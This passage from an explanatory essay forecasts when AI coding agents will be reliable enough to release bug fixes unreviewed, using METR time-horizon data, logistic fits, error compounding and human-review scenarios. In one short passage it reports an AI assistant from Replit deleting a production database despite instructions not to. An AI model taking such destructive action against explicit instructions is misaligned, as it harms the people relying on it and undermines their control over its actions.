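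Waymo and the makers of ChestLink narrowed what their systems handle. Chatbot developers cannot easily do this, because a chatbot accepts any question. Declining to answer serves the same purpose, but the model has to decide for each question whether to decline. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA were not getting better at making that decision.

Language models are also broader than the systems in all four fields, so a better training method can improve translation, programming and mathematics in one release. This makes a sudden improvement like AlphaFold's more likely than it was for any single-purpose system. It also means that one release can make some things worse. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on its general index over the previous Sol but lost 3 on its coding index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about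 code. Waymo's August 2025 software update similarly made its cars worse at handling school buses.

The harm from an uncaught error varies more than in any of the earlier fields, because people use the same model to get a dinner recipe and to run a company's systems. A cook usually notices a wrong recipe. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

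## How can the record be used to forecast when a model will be reliable enough?

Many of the failed forecasts in radiology and driving gave a date without a failure rate, or a capability without the conditions in which it had to work. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by working through six steps:

1. State the task and the failure rate that its users can tolerate.
2. Find the current failure rate in real use.
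3. Measure how fast it is falling.
4. Ask whether the builders can get examples of the cases that still fail.
5. Look for ways to narrow the task or add a human check.
6. Give a range of dates.

Suppose a software company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its program and release the fixes without anyone reading them. Each fix would take a skilled programmer about an hour.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a good repair saves an hour and a bad one takes 20 hours to find and undo. If one repair in 100 is bad, the company saves 99 hours and loses 20. If five are bad, it saves 95 hours and loses 100. The company therefore sets a target of 99% good repairs, and counts a repair as bad if its own programmers would have rejected it. By the 3/n rule, it would need to see about 300 repairs in a row without a bad one to be confident that the agent had met the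 target.

### The current rate in real work

Code can pass its tests and still not be ready to use. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet real requests from software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers who read 15 of its changes found none that a project could accept as it stood.

That model is nearly two years old. The best public figures for current models are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers agents doing the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model). Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful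 tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such figures with forecasts based on benchmarks. He extrapolated from benchmark scores that the best models in September should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents managed in real work, which would be about 12 minutes. His benchmark figure is probably too high, since METR's estimate two months later was about 27 hours for only 50% success. But when he compared the same models on both measures, the gap was still 33-fold.

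The example company would do better to test the agent on its own past faults. Until it has, 12 minutes at 80% success is a sensible starting point.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the trend by comparing models with people. Its main test set has 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs each model about six times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

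ln(p / (1 - p)) = α - β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and α and β are the fitted parameters. The odds of success, p / (1 - p), are 1 at 50%, 4 at 80%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor, which β determines.

The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. Neither is the time the model itself takes. A 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

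In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

### From 50% to 99%

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives the steepness of the curve, and the steepness gives the delay before a model reaches higher reliability. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon:

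- A fifth is log2(5) = 2.32 halvings of task length.
- Those halvings raise the odds from 1 to 4, so β = ln(4) / 2.32 = 0.597.
- Reaching 99% takes ln(99) / 0.597 = 7.7 halvings.
- Reaching 99.9% takes ln(999) / 0.597 = 11.6 halvings.

If the whole curve of success rate against task length moves towards longer tasks by one doubling every 3.6 months, a task that a model now completes half the time will reach 99% success after 7.7 doublings, or about 28 months, and 99.9% after about 42 months. Beyond 99%, each nine takes about 14 months. This is similar to Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work.

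METR's estimates for actual models have mostly given wider gaps than this. The GPT-5 figures are in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag to 99% | Lag to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | | | 5 | 28 months | 42 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 months | 44 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | about 5 h | 42 min | 7 | 34 months | 51 months |
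| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate, February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 63 min | 14 | 45 months | 68 months |

OpenAI's work figures also suggest that the 50% horizon is around 14 times the 80% horizon, if the hours are human working time. Success was 46% on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon is probably close to that length, while the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times. But this comparison covers only two models, measured on different versions of the test set.

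### Weak points in the estimate

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If a model's 50% horizon is 27 hours, and that is 5 times its 80% horizon, the fitted curve puts its 99% horizon at about 8 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the curve is least informative in the range where the 99% horizon falls.

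The set also has few long tasks. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and experts estimated how long humans would take on 29% of all the tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Statisticians also disagree about the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* put it at about 5 minutes, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave about twice METR's figure for the leading models. The calculation above gives a lag to 99% of almost six years if the horizon is 5 minutes, and 22 months if it is 84 minutes, double METR's figure.

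Mislabelled tasks distort the result differently. If faulty instructions or scoring make 5% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model scores 95% and never has a 99% horizon. A measured success rate of 80% then means 84% on the valid tasks. With a measured ratio of 5, correcting for this makes the curve steeper and shortens the lag to 99% from 28 months to about 24.

The trend could also speed up or level off. The same reanalysis fitted four growth curves to METR's data about equally well. The projected 50% horizon reached one month of work in September 2028 on average with steady exponential growth, and in November 2027 with accelerating growth. With growth that levels off, it almost never reached that length.

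The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about four months.

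METR described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its November report. It had to build new tasks because the best models were solving most of the old ones. It also tested work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

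### How errors multiply over steps

A repair involves many steps, such as finding the fault, changing the code and checking that nothing else broke. A 100-step job with 99% success per step succeeds 37% of the time, and raising that to 99% requires 99.99% success per step.

If the agent checks its work and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. But catching a mistake only helps if the agent can correct it. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on one task all had the same result 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent, so an agent that fails once will often fail again. If it catches nine mistakes in ten but can correct only half of those, the whole task succeeds 58% of the time.

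If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. In METR's estimates it has been 5.5 to 14 times the 80% horizon, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Compared with what a constant risk would predict, models do better on long tasks but worse on short ones, so 99% reliability is further away.

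### Failing cases, narrower tasks and human checks

The example company can easily collect failing cases, because it has years of past faults, the repairs its programmers accepted, and tests that a program can run. A model can practise on these any number of times. But the company has no quick way to collect repairs that pass the tests but that a programmer would reject, because a person has to judge each one. In 2025, METR's reviewers found that models wrote repairs of this kind.

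Narrowing the task could make a model reliable enough sooner than waiting for better models would. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of complex inference coding, so their odds of success were 11 times higher on the checks. On the fitted curves, that difference equals four to seven doublings, or 15 to 24 months of progress. The company might let the agent release only the kinds of repair it has a good record on. But METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If the repairs involved much of that, the forecast date would be 19 to 24 months later.

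A human check also makes the agent usable sooner. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes reading each repair and catches nine in ten of the bad ones. Even if the agent fails about 9% of the time, only about 1% of the released repairs will be bad. The company still saves most of each hour.

### A range of dates

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes in real work, meaning they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of that length. Extending that horizon to an hour takes 2.3 doublings. Raising the success rate on hour-long tasks from 80% to 99% takes another 5.4 doublings if the 50% horizon is 5 times the 80% horizon, or 8.8 if it is 14 times.

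| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer reads every repair | 4 to 5 | 3.6 | November 2027 to February 2028 |
| Nobody reads them, ratio 5 | 7.7 | 3.6 | January 2029 |
| Nobody reads them, ratio 14 | 11.1 | 3.6 | January 2030 |
| Nobody reads them, ratio 14, slower trend | 11.1 | 7 | Early 2033 |

If the forecast started from METR's 27 hours instead of from real work, it would give October 2027 for unread repairs at a ratio of 5. That is 15 months too early if OpenAI's figures are the better guide.

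The slower trend in the last row is the pace METR first estimated, for models from 2019 to 2025. It might be right for real work, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. The record in driving suggests an even worse case, in which the remaining failures are of kinds nobody has recorded. The agent would then keep working well on familiar repairs for years while the company kept a programmer for the rest. As in radiology, an agent tested at one company might also do worse at another.

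The optimistic case comes from protein structure and translation, where a new method removed many failures at once. A method that made the agent's failures ten times rarer would help as much as the programmer who catches nine bad repairs in ten. It would bring forward the date when repairs can go unread to about the winter of 2027 to 2028.

A fair forecast for unread repairs is therefore 2028 to 2033, with 2029 and 2030 the most likely years and some chance that it takes longer. The range is wide, but a single date would hide how much the forecast depends on the slope of one curve. Cotra's experience also supports giving a range. In January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours, with a middle estimate of 24. By March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, though measured on different tasks,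 is close to her original middle estimate.

### What should change the forecast

The most informative single number is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon in real work. If it fell from 14 to 5, the forecast date for unread repairs would be about a year and a half earlier, even if the 50% horizon had not grown. A longer 50% horizon with an unchanged 80% horizon should not make that date earlier.

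The next measure is how often people have to step in, which OpenAI already tracks. If the share of successful long tasks in which people step in fell from more than half to one in twenty, that would be strong evidence that benchmark gains were carrying over to real work.

A forecaster should also watch whether companies keep human review. If software companies start releasing agents' repairs without reading them, accept liability for any damage, and then extend the practice to more kinds of repair, the agents are probably reliable enough for that work. If the companies start and then restrict the practice, as Waymo did with freeways, the forecaster should predict a later date, whatever the benchmark results.
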